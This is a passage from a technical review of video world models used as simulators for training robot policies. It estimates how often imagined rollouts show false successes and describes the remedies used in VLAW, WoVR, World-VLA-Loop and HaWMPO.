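When trained only on expert demonstrations, the simulator showed more than half of the failed attempts as successes. If a policy really succeeded in one attempt out of ten and the simulator made errors at these rates, only about 16 per cent of the simulated successes would be real, even with a perfect judge. After the simulator had trained on the policy's own attempts, about 66 per cent would be real. The second estimate is rough because it relies on a sample with one error in 20, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 25 per cent.

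A simulator can show some failures as successes and still underestimate a policy's overall success rate, so this optimism is compatible with Ctrl-World's low scores for all three policies. If a policy really succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the simulator shows half of its successes and a fifth of its failures as successes, the simulated success rate is only 41 per cent, but about 15 per cent of the simulated successes are false. Reinforcement learning can make false successes more common if they are easier to produce than real ones. A developer therefore can't treat a low average score as evidence that the simulator produces no false successes.

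The policy's own attempts help because they include the mistakes it makes. In VLAW, Guo and colleagues collected 50 physical attempts per type of task in each of two rounds, and used them to update both the video model and a vision-language model that judged success. To reduce false positives further, they accepted an attempt only if the judge's probability for "yes" was high enough. They then generated 500 attempts per task and trained π0.5 on the accepted ones and the real successes. Across five types of task, including scooping snacks and erasing a whiteboard, physical success rose by 39.2 percentage points, and the generated attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points. The data used to fine-tune the video model included all five types.

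Jiang and colleagues also update WoVR's video model as the policy changes. They shorten the video it has to generate by starting many imagined attempts from an image recorded shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail. If each generated second had a 3 per cent chance of a serious error, 54 per cent of 20-second attempts would be free of serious errors, compared with 86 per cent of five-second attempts.

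On LIBERO, this raised a weak policy's average success from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent, using 2,500 episodes in the benchmark for each group of tasks. Direct reinforcement learning with the same number of episodes reached 44.6 per cent. An earlier method of practising in a video model, without these safeguards, reached 50.9 per cent and made no progress on the longest tasks. Here too, the video model had learned from attempts at the same tasks.

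Other remedies try to detect the errors. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) finds that near misses are a particular problem, and trains its video model to predict success or failure together with the images. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a network that estimates how unreliable each imagined attempt is, from signs such as inconsistent depth, and gives less weight in training to the attempts that seem unreliable. The method improved results on LIBERO, but the paper acknowledges that its hand-designed signs may miss some kinds of error. For example, a video could be smooth and consistent but show a grip holding when it would really have slipped.

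These remedies are hardest to apply to a new motion. To find one, a policy must try movements unlike those in its data, and *WoVR+* (2026) reports that overly random exploration makes the video model's errors worse. Updating the model on physical attempts would help, but it requires some of the robot time and scene resetting that the simulator was supposed to save. If the first 50 attempts at unscrewing a lid all fail, the video model can learn from them what a slipping grip looks like, but it would still have to rely on web video or recordings of other tasks to generate the lid coming off.
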